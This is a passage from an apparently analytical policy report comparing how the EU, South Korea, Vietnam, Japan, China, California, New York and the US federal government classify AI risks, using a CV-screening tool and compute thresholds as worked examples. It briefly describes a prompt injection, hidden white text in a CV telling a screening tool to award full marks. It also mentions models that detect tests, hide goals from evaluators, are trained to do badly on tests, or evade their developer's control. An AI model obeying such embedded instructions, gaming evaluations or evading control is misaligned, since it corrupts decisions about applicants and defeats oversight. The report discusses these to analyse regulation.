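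The experts considered 24 risks over five years and rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity if governments and organisations take no extra measures.

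| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Average probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

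On average, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 of the 24 risks. In a scenario where governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. None fell below 5%. These percentages cannot be added together, since one event could count under several headings.

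Individual experts' answers varied much more widely than the intervals in the table, which show how precisely the study measured the panel's average. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment. When each expert picked up to three risks that concerned them most, no more than 27% chose any one risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by number of picks but twentieth by severity.

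The experts also agreed least in the middle of the scale when they rated how vulnerable different groups, such as AI users and developers, are to each risk. They reached consensus on 81% of the pairings of group and risk they rated "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those they rated "moderately vulnerable". This is awkward for lawmakers, who need the most help with borderline cases.

Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about vulnerability as largely factual, so better data could settle it, but disagreement about who is responsible for a risk is largely about values. Most experts gave the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One participant objected that a knife maker held responsible for stabbings would end up selling only blunt knives. More data on AI harms would not resolve that dispute, which concerns the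 duty in the last of the six steps.

The panel was far from representative of the world. About 79% of those who gave a region came from North America or Europe, while two people came from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean. Specialists who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The panelists were not chosen for forecasting skill, and research on long-range forecasts suggests that experts in a field often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than the best forecasters do. The number of panelists with relevant expertise ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm.

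The severity scale involves value judgments. It puts a million deaths, a $100 billion loss and the global collapse of democracy on the same level, though Saeri and colleagues accept that these may not be equivalent. After a pilot test, they raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, partly because some harms already exceeded the lower figure each year. A $50 billion loss now falls into a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic".

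A government could reasonably use the study to decide which risks to investigate first. But the percentages are too uncertain to base a legal threshold on. A country that cares more about democracy than about financial losses could also accept every answer in the study and still rank the risks differently.

### A proposal for intolerable risks

Some risks may be so serious that a government should not allow them. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to define thresholds for such risks, and governments planned to work on their own. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) sets out how both could do so. These risks include severe harm to public safety, human rights, equality or the economy, and unwelcome changes to a society's values. The harm could come from deliberate misuse, a malfunction, or the gradual accumulation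 of smaller problems.

The proposed thresholds often depend on what a model can do. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model would cross the threshold if it were substantially more useful to an attacker than sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. For cyberattacks, one of the conditions is that AI changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can keep up.

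Raman and colleagues want "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. They would place the line at a "substantial" increase in risk, leaving a margin before it becomes "severe". Some thresholds should also ignore a model's safeguards, because users can often get around them. But a small, measurable increase in a model's abilities should prompt further investigation, not an automatic ban. Otherwise developers would have a reason to avoid looking for such increases.

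The proposal also gives developers two ways to deal with uncertainty. They can compare the threshold with the average estimate of a model's effect or with the upper end of the confidence interval, the range that allows for chance variation in the test. In the worked example, A would classify the model as high-risk either way, because the average of $20 million and the upper end of $50 million are both above its $10 million threshold. If the threshold were $30 million, the model would be high-risk only under the upper-end rule. Bengio's advice to be guided by the stakes favours that rule for irreversible harms. Using it for all harms would place heavy duties on many harmless products because nobody had tested them thoroughly.

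Raman and colleagues recommend a larger test if the confidence interval overlaps the threshold. This will help if the first test was too small, but not if evaluators disagree about what counts as a successful attack.

The proposal does not supply the numbers. Its examples of more precise thresholds contain placeholders such as "x%" and "y%", and Raman and colleagues explicitly decline to draw red lines. They want regulators, not companies alone, to set risk tolerances, and they recognise that tolerance varies between countries. A rich country may be able to withstand infrastructure damage that would be catastrophic elsewhere.

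This is hard to reconcile with their view that intolerable risks are "absolute" and that no benefit could justify them. If tolerance varies, A may tolerate a risk that B finds intolerable. The word "absolute" fits an engineered pandemic, which no country could be sure of containing, much better than it fits an attack on a few hospitals.

### Testing whether a difference is justified

Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence a scientist requires, but insists that they "cannot act in place of evidence". The same principle gives a simple way to test whether a government's category depends on the evidence, which is to ask what new finding would make the government change it. If no conceivable finding would, the category has some other basis.

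Country B passes this test with its threshold of $10 million. It has 50 attempts a year at $1 million each, so it would reclassify the model if the success rate rose by more than 20 percentage points.

Suppose that country C has the same hospitals, attackers and threshold as A but classifies the model as low-risk because the developer has promised to build a data centre there. C's ministers might say openly that the investment is worth $20 million a year in extra expected harm. This would be an exception to their own threshold, and voters might object, but the ministers would not be denying the evidence. If they said instead that the model adds no risk, when every estimate lies between 0.5 and 5 points, they would be misstating the evidence to suit their decision. A government that justified a ban by claiming $500 million of harm, ten times the highest estimate for A, would be making the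 same mistake.

A government could pass the test by choosing its threshold after seeing the estimates, so its treatment of similar risks is also worth checking. If B restricts AI models that add $0.5 million of harm but tolerates $10 million from faulty hospital software, it should be able to explain why. One acceptable reason might be that AI-assisted attacks could grow much faster than ordinary software failures. Using the top of the range of estimates for foreign models and the bottom for domestic ones would be harder to defend.

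Some legal categories do not rest on risk estimates. A parliament may ban a use of AI because it considers the practice degrading, however accurate the system is. This does not mean it has ignored the evidence, unless it also claims that science has shown the system to be inaccurate.

The test covers only a government's reasoning about harm at home, so a category could pass it and still leave other countries exposed. It also requires the government to disclose its local data, its threshold and its rule for dealing with uncertainty, although the Bletchley Declaration doesn't oblige it to publish any of these. A government may have good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a list of vulnerable hospitals would help attackers. National totals would reveal much less, and the calculation for A and B needs only those totals.

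## How countries classify uses of AI

Most laws that sort AI into categories do so by use, so one model can fall into several categories. Under the EU's AI Act, a restaurant that writes its menus with a general-purpose language model has no special duties. If a shop's customer-service chatbot runs on the same model, customers have to know they are talking to a machine. If a software company sells a tool that uses the model to rank job applicants, the tool is a high-risk system. The Act also bans employers from using the model to read their staff's emotions, with few exceptions.

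The model's abilities are the same in all four cases, but exposure, vulnerability and the rights at stake differ. Some laws also single out the most powerful models by training compute or capability, but those rules have little effect on everyday products such as hiring software.

### Lists written into law: the EU and South Korea

The EU's AI Act bans some practices, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires disclosure for others, such as chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves the rest alone. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body has to check under product safety law. It can also be high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a list of uses that pose a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The *Comparative table* compiled in July 2025 by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, lists the eight areas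 Annex III covers: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy.

EU legislators wrote the list, but the provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, applies it first. A provider that believes its listed system poses no significant risk can avoid the high-risk duties by documenting its reasons and registering the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment. Other providers of listed systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design their systems so that people can oversee them. Fines under the Act range from €7.5 million or 1% of global turnover to €35 million or 7%, depending on the violation.

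The European Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses under powers in the Act, but a new ban requires new legislation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), passed in July and usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026. The Omnibus also narrowed the product route to the high-risk category. Software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people or property.

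The most important change for hiring tools is that the high-risk duties for Annex III uses will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The duties for AI in regulated products will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards to support the Act. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. Without standards, each company must decide for itself what counts as, for example, adequate human oversight, and may find out later that a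 regulator disagrees.

For some products, the delay will last longer than 16 months. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same model without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. A company with a screening tool on the market in November 2027 will therefore have a reason to avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make the tool fairer.

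*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), by a legal scholar who considers the high-risk duties excessive, dismisses the changes as "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only bought itself time. This is fair for hiring, since employment is still on the list and the duties are still coming. But the delay means that a job applicant rejected by a biased tool in early 2027 will not have the protection that the original timetable promised.

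South Korea's AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, has a simpler scheme. It bans nothing and applies most of its duties to a single category, "high-impact" AI. A system qualifies if it can significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights and it operates in a listed area. The areas include drinking water, nuclear materials, medical devices, the evaluation of school pupils, and judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan screening".

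Companies that provide high-impact AI must notify users in advance, manage risks, plan how to explain the system's results, protect users, keep a human in charge and retain records of these measures. The president can add areas to the high-impact category by decree, which is quicker than amending the Act. The main difference from the EU is the penalty. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), and it applies only to some violations. A large recruitment company could easily pay that, so it has much less reason to comply with the Korean rules than it will with the European ones.

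### Vietnam's three tiers and the prime minister's list

Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, sorts systems into three risk tiers, according to the English translation on the government's news portal (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). High-risk systems can cause significant harm to life, health, legitimate rights and interests, or national security. Medium-risk systems can confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. Everything else is low-risk. The criteria include a system's effect on human rights and safety, the sector it is used in, and how many people it reaches.

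Providers classify their own systems before putting them into use, and must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology if they rate a system medium or high risk. If the ministry finds that a provider has been careless or dishonest, it can order a new classification or suspend the system. An employer or other organisation that uses the system keeps the provider's classification, but must review it with the provider if a modification creates new or higher risks.

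In practice, Vietnam's prime minister decides which AI systems are regulated as high-risk, the law's top tier. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that the heavier duties apply only to systems listed in Decision 33, which was issued on 30 June 2026 and took effect on 15 August. A system could fit the law's broad definition of high risk and still avoid those duties if the prime minister left it off the list. The prime minister can also change the list without going back to the National Assembly.

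Vietnam Briefing counts 46 systems on the list. Transport has 31, including highly automated driving and air traffic management, and the others are in ethnic and religious affairs (7), education (3), healthcare (2), banking (2) and the courts (1). An outside body must certify some systems before use, while providers can assess the rest themselves. Providers of listed systems must also manage risks, document the quality of their data, and pay for damage even when they have followed every rule. Most systems have until 1 March 2027 to comply, but those already operating in healthcare, education and finance have six months longer.

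### Japan and China: guidance instead of binding tiers

Japan's AI Promotion Act does not classify AI systems, ban any uses or impose fines. The government writes guidelines consistent with international standards, businesses must cooperate with government measures, and the only sanction is a "name and shame" mechanism, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Officials could set stricter expectations for hiring software by publishing a new guideline, but they would presumably need new legislation to enforce it with fines. Japan's employment and privacy laws still apply to employers, whatever software they use.

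China's risk tiers are detailed but not binding. In September 2025, two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. One of them was TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. The framework has five levels of risk. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, translates them as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The level depends on how intelligent the system is and on the setting and scale of its use.

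The framework leaves classification to others and calls for the regulators of each sector to adapt its grading system to their own field. A banking regulator and a health regulator could end up with different tests for the same level. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare the framework to the voluntary risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster.

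On 15 July 2026, TC260 published a draft national standard for grading AI applications. Developers and operators would first describe an application by its setting, its task (such as generating content or supporting decisions) and its capabilities, then grade it by judging how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be. The overall level would be the highest level given to any one risk, so a hiring tool with a low physical risk but a "relatively serious" ethical one would be graded relatively serious. The draft does not list scale, one of the framework's three factors, as a separate heading, but scale could still count towards severity.

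The standard's status in December 2026 is uncertain. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* both give 13 September 2027 as the closing date for comments, which would make the consultation 14 months long. But 13 September 2026 would be 60 days after publication, a common consultation period for Chinese standards, so "2027" may be a mistake. In that case, TC260 could already be revising the draft.

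Even a final version would normally be voluntary, but a company might still find the grade hard to ignore. Chinese regulators often use such standards to judge whether a company has complied with binding laws, including the law on personal information. Fines under that law can reach 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. State-owned companies may also require their suppliers to meet the standard.

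### One hiring tool under five sets of rules

Suppose a software company sells a tool, built on a general-purpose model, that reads CVs, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and shows the 20 highest scorers to a recruiter. The table shows the tool's legal position in each jurisdiction in December 2026.

| Place | Category | Who decides | Duties that follow | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | High-risk | Legislators list employment; the provider applies the list | Risk management, data checks, documentation, logs, human oversight | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
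| South Korea | High-impact, if it significantly affects applicants' rights | The Act sets the test; the company applies it | Advance notice, risk management, explanations, human supervision, records | In force, with low fines |
| Vietnam | Low-risk, or medium-risk if applicants could mistake AI for a person | The provider, but only the prime minister's list triggers high-risk duties | Low: answer to the authorities if there are signs of harm or illegality. Medium: also notify the ministry and disclose the use of AI | In force; hiring is not on the list |
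| Japan | None | Nobody, because the law has no tiers | Cooperate with government measures | In force, with no fines |
| China | No fixed level | Developers and operators, under the draft standard; sector regulators may adapt the framework | None from the grade itself; the law on personal information applies | Framework voluntary, standard in draft |

For most of 2027, South Korea will be the only one of the five where screening applicants subjects this tool to special duties. The EU's rules are the strictest, but they won't apply until December 2027.

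Small changes to the product would move it between categories. If the company added video interviews and the tool inferred applicants' emotions from their faces, it could fall under the EU's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces. If the company interviewed applicants through a chatbot that they might mistake for a human recruiter, the tool would probably become medium-risk in Vietnam. In China, a national recruitment website would have reason to expect a higher risk level under the framework's three factors than a small firm using the same software to fill two vacancies.

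The legal effect of the recruiter's role also varies by jurisdiction. In the EU and South Korea, human oversight is one of the duties that come with the category. In Vietnam, many of the listed systems count as high-risk only if their output is the sole basis for a decision, so meaningful human review can take a system out of the category. This gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer, but a recruiter who approves 200 scores in ten minutes is barely reviewing them, and a regulator would need to watch the process to detect this.

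Vietnam also seems to treat hiring inconsistently. The prime minister's list includes AI systems that automatically make credit decisions, but not ones that automatically reject job applicants. South Korea names employment and loan screening together as examples of the same kind of judgment. Both plainly affect a person's legitimate rights and interests, which is part of Vietnam's own definition of high risk. The criteria in Vietnam's law give no reason to treat them differently, though there may be a good one, for example if the banking regulator is better prepared to supervise AI than the employment regulator.

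### Why the categories differ

The European bans are based mainly on constitutional rights. The European Union justifies the new bans by citing articles of its Charter of Fundamental Rights, including those on human dignity, private life, non-discrimination and the rights of the child. It also weighs these rights against freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, which is one reason the ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented. By contrast, Sheehan and Singer identify control of politically sensitive content as the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy and discrimination as secondary concerns.

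Existing laws for particular sectors also affect how countries classify a system. Until the Omnibus, AI in industrial machinery was due to come under both the AI Act and the EU's machinery regulation. Legislators moved most of the duties into the machinery regulation, citing overlaps and the specific nature of the sector, and told the Commission to add matching safety requirements to it by August 2028. The risk from the machines has not changed, and the level of protection is supposed to stay consistent with the AI Act. A foreign observer who compared only the two versions of the AI Act could easily mistake the move for a change of view about the risk.

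Vietnam's AI law sets industrial policy as well as risk tiers. It calls AI "an important driving force for growth", gives priority to domestic AI technology, offers tax and investment incentives, and helps small companies with the cost of conformity assessments. When presenting the draft, the science minister described its safeguards for high-risk systems as modelled on the EU and South Korea and its support for development as similar to Japan's, according to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*. Japan's Act is mainly about promoting AI, with provisions on research, shared computing power and education. The EU also gave competitiveness as a reason for some of its 2026 amendments. Vietnam's measures show that its government wanted to limit the burden on companies, but they don't prove that it left hiring off its list to help the software industry.

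The EU's delay is the clearest evidence that administrative capacity matters, because legislators postponed the duties without changing their minds about which uses are dangerous. Vietnam has had similar trouble. Providers there are supposed to notify the ministry through a national online portal. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) reported that the portal had not launched by early June 2026, three months after the law took effect, and that the government had announced no other formal way to submit a notification. A list of 46 systems is also much easier for a small regulator to police than a general definition of significant harm, whether or not that was the intention.

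Capacity is a less obvious explanation in China, which had registered more than 700 generative AI models by the end of 2025. The government dropped a comprehensive AI law from its 2025 legislative agenda and chose pilots, standards and narrower rules instead. Experts can revise a standard more quickly than a legislature can amend a law, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. However, this approach makes it harder for companies and the public to tell what is compulsory.

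### How little depends on frontier models

The categories in the table would not change if the next *International AI Safety Report* concluded that frontier models had become twice as good at hacking, or that they hid their goals from evaluators more often. The hiring tool would still be high-risk in the EU and unclassified in Japan. The same would be true if it ran on a simple statistical formula from 2015 that met the legal definition of AI.

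If auditors found that AI tools for screening job applicants rejected women 30% more often than equally qualified men, the Vietnamese government would have a strong reason to add hiring to its list, and the Japanese government would have a strong reason to issue a guideline. That evidence would come from studies of employers and applicants in each country. The international assessments are of limited help here because they have gaps on bias and on poorer countries.

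Findings about general-purpose models are more useful once a system is in a category. The EU's high-risk duties cover unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack as well as bias. The UN panel found that hidden commands can hijack AI agents. An applicant might try this by adding white text on a white background to a CV, telling the tool to award 100 points. A provider that knew of the panel's finding would have to test for this to meet the EU's requirements on robustness and cybersecurity, though the tool's category would stay the same.

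Two of the schemes take some account of what a model can do. The EU's ban on sexual images made without consent covers a general-purpose image generator if it foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images and its provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. A generator's legality can therefore depend on how good its filters are, whatever its provider meant it for. Legislators added this ban because such tools had become widespread, so evidence did change a category, but that evidence was about cheap and common products more than about the most advanced models.

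China's framework goes further, because a system's level of intelligence is one of the three factors it uses to grade risk. If scientists showed that a new generation of models could plan and act with far less supervision, a Chinese regulator following the framework would have grounds to raise the risk grade of a hiring tool built on one, even if employers used the tool exactly as before. A European regulator would first check whether the tool was still meant for hiring.

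Governments could therefore agree on every finding about frontier AI in both international assessments and still differ over hiring in the ways shown in the table's five rows. They disagree about how much protection applicants should have, which laws already provide it, and what companies and regulators can manage.

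## How countries single out frontier models

Rules for frontier models apply to the model itself, so they can cover a general-purpose model before anyone builds a hiring tool on it. Governments identify these models by setting a threshold for training compute, testing what a model can do, defining the harm they want to prevent, or naming individual models. Most rules combine two or more of these methods.

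### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The totals are so large that laws express them as powers of ten. The number 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as large.

A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. For an ordinary language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens takes about 5×10^24 FLOP.

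The developer's hardware provides a second estimate. If 10,000 chips each perform 4×10^14 operations a second, they finish the same job in about two weeks. An auditor with access to the chip records could repeat the calculation.

Testing a model's abilities is much less convenient than measuring the computing used to train it. Tests require a trained model, and their results depend on the testers' skill and on whether the model detects the test. The model's behavior does not affect the measure of computing, although its developer can conceal how much was used.

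### The compute rules

The EU has the lowest compute threshold. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission after the July 2026 amendments, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which makes it a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Compute is a stand-in for capability, because the Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

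Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the limit or it becomes known that it will. The provider can argue that the model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. *Annex XIII* of the Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools. The criteria also include the model's reach, so the Commission can take account of exposure as well as hazard. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it.

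South Korea's threshold is ten times higher. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP count as "high-performance AI", and that their operators may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life. Korean officials chose the number partly because American rules used it. Compute alone may not be enough to put a system in this category, since a draft safety notice combines it with "additional risk-based criteria", according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

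Officials called these safety duties a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). South Korea may have been the first country to adopt them, but the EU's duties for systemic-risk models had applied since August 2025. The Korean duties may also have applied to nobody at first. In January 2026, the government believed that no existing model met the threshold, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*.

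California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. This total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning or other material changes, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A developer that uses 9×10^25 operations to train a model and another 2×10^25 to improve it has made a frontier model. Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

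New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same compute figure. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version also used compute to identify large developers, but amendments signed in March 2026 replaced this with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

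### Three models under four laws

Suppose three companies, each with $2 billion in annual revenue, release general-purpose language models in all four places. None of the models is open-source. The table shows the duties that follow from each model's training compute, using New York's rules as they will stand in January 2027.

| Law | 5×10^24 FLOP | 5×10^25 FLOP | 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
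| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | The same, plus notification, safety testing, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | The same as for 5×10^25 |
| South Korea's AI Framework Act | None | None | Risk management, user protection and reporting, if the model also meets the risk-based criteria |
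| California's SB 53 | None | None | A published safety framework, a transparency report, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | None | A published safety framework, disclosures, incident reports |

The provider of the smallest model has duties in the EU because the Commission's guidelines set a much lower compute threshold for treating a model as general-purpose. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) gives the indicative threshold as 10^23 FLOP, for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. *Article 53* of the Act sets out the basic duties and exempts open-source models from the first two in the table, unless they present systemic risk. *Article 55* sets out the additional duties. The Commission has been able to enforce both sets since 2 August 2026.

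The laws differ most in how they treat the middle model. In the EU, its provider must look for ways it could cause large-scale harm, while the other three laws do not cover it. Differences in local hospitals or attackers cannot explain this, because none of the compute figures depends on them. California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", although they accepted that those companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that another law might then be needed.

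In California, a developer's duties also depend on its revenue. If the company with the largest model earned $100 million a year instead of $2 billion, it would not need a safety framework, but it would still have to report serious incidents, tell the truth about catastrophic risk, and publish a short report on such things as the model's intended uses. The model would be equally dangerous at either level of revenue, so the revenue test reflects whether a company can afford the paperwork.

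### Why compute is a rough guide to danger

More training compute has generally produced more capable models, but the relationship changes as developers find better methods. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that needed slightly more than 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would need about 5×10^25 in 2027 and just over 6×10^24 in 2030. A model with the same abilities would therefore fall below California's limit after one year and the EU's after four.

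Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which gives it some of the larger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. A model can also improve after training if it gets better tools or more time to work on a problem. A specialised model for designing proteins or toxic molecules might need far less compute than a chatbot. The Bletchley definition of frontier AI includes narrow systems with dangerous abilities, but SB 53 covers only models designed for general use.

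A model can also pose less risk than its training compute suggests. A failed training run can use 10^26 operations and produce a poor model, and a capable model may have safeguards that make its most dangerous abilities hard to use.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called the Korean compute thresholds "blunt" in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) and preferred oversight based on performance. This is a fair criticism of any law that relies on compute alone. It is a weaker criticism of the EU's rules, where compute creates a presumption that a provider can challenge and the Commission can designate a capable model that falls below the threshold. Compute is easy to measure, which makes it useful for deciding which models to test in more depth.

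The thresholds also need regular revision. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions by January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered.

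### Putting a number on catastrophe

SB 53 also defines the harm it is meant to prevent. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

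- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere, and from lawful activity by the federal government.

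The definition can exclude harm that exceeds its thresholds. If a criminal gang used a model to shut down a group of hospitals and 60 patients died, the death toll would be high enough. But the risk appears to fall outside the definition because people directed the attack, nobody used one of the listed weapons, and the model did as its users asked. The same attack would fall inside if an AI agent carried it out without human supervision. The single-incident rule also excludes damage that builds up over separate incidents, so 250 unrelated attacks costing $5 million each would not count as a catastrophe, even though they would cause $1.25 billion of damage in total.

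The EU has no equivalent numbers. Its definition of systemic risk refers to "significant impact" on the EU market and to negative effects that can spread at scale. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission lists weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers must address. This list is broader than California's, but without numbers, a company will find it harder to tell when a harm is large enough to count.

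Sources also define "catastrophic" differently. In the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, it meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The thresholds in California's SB 53 are 20,000 times lower for deaths and 100 times lower for losses. A legislator who quoted the survey's 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities in a debate about SB 53 would be citing an estimate for a much larger disaster than the law's definition requires.

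California's SB 53 sets how severe a catastrophe must be but gives no figure for its likelihood, so one company could read "foreseeable and material" as a 1% chance and another as a 0.01% chance. Each large developer must publish the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but it chooses them itself. This leaves much of the decision about risk tolerance to the companies. Raman and colleagues wanted regulators to make that decision, and they have the better argument, because the companies profit from the models while other people bear most of the harm.

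California's law covers models that nobody outside the company has used. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. A compute threshold makes this practical because a developer knows that the law covers its model before there is any product to inspect.

### A secret test in the United States

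The US federal government bases its category on capability. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gives officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, makes the decision after consulting other officials.

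Developers can then join a voluntary framework. They can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. They can also work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or approval before release.

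A test of cyber capabilities could treat the three models in the table quite differently from a compute rule. If the 5×10^24 model had learned to hack from a larger one, the NSA could designate it and leave out a 5×10^26 model that hacks badly. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls the benchmark a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than President Joe Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked. In principle this is right, because the test measures something much closer to the danger than compute does. But the test covers only hacking, and Trump's order provides no way to designate a model that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at helping people make a biological virus.

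In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, identifies other gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the problems. Outsiders can hardly judge how serious these gaps are. In early August, the White House said the framework was complete but would not reveal its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

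The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The government still declined to produce key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer could train a model to do badly on a published test, and the questions might contain details of real software flaws. These reasons apply much less to the general threshold or the list of covered models.

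### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

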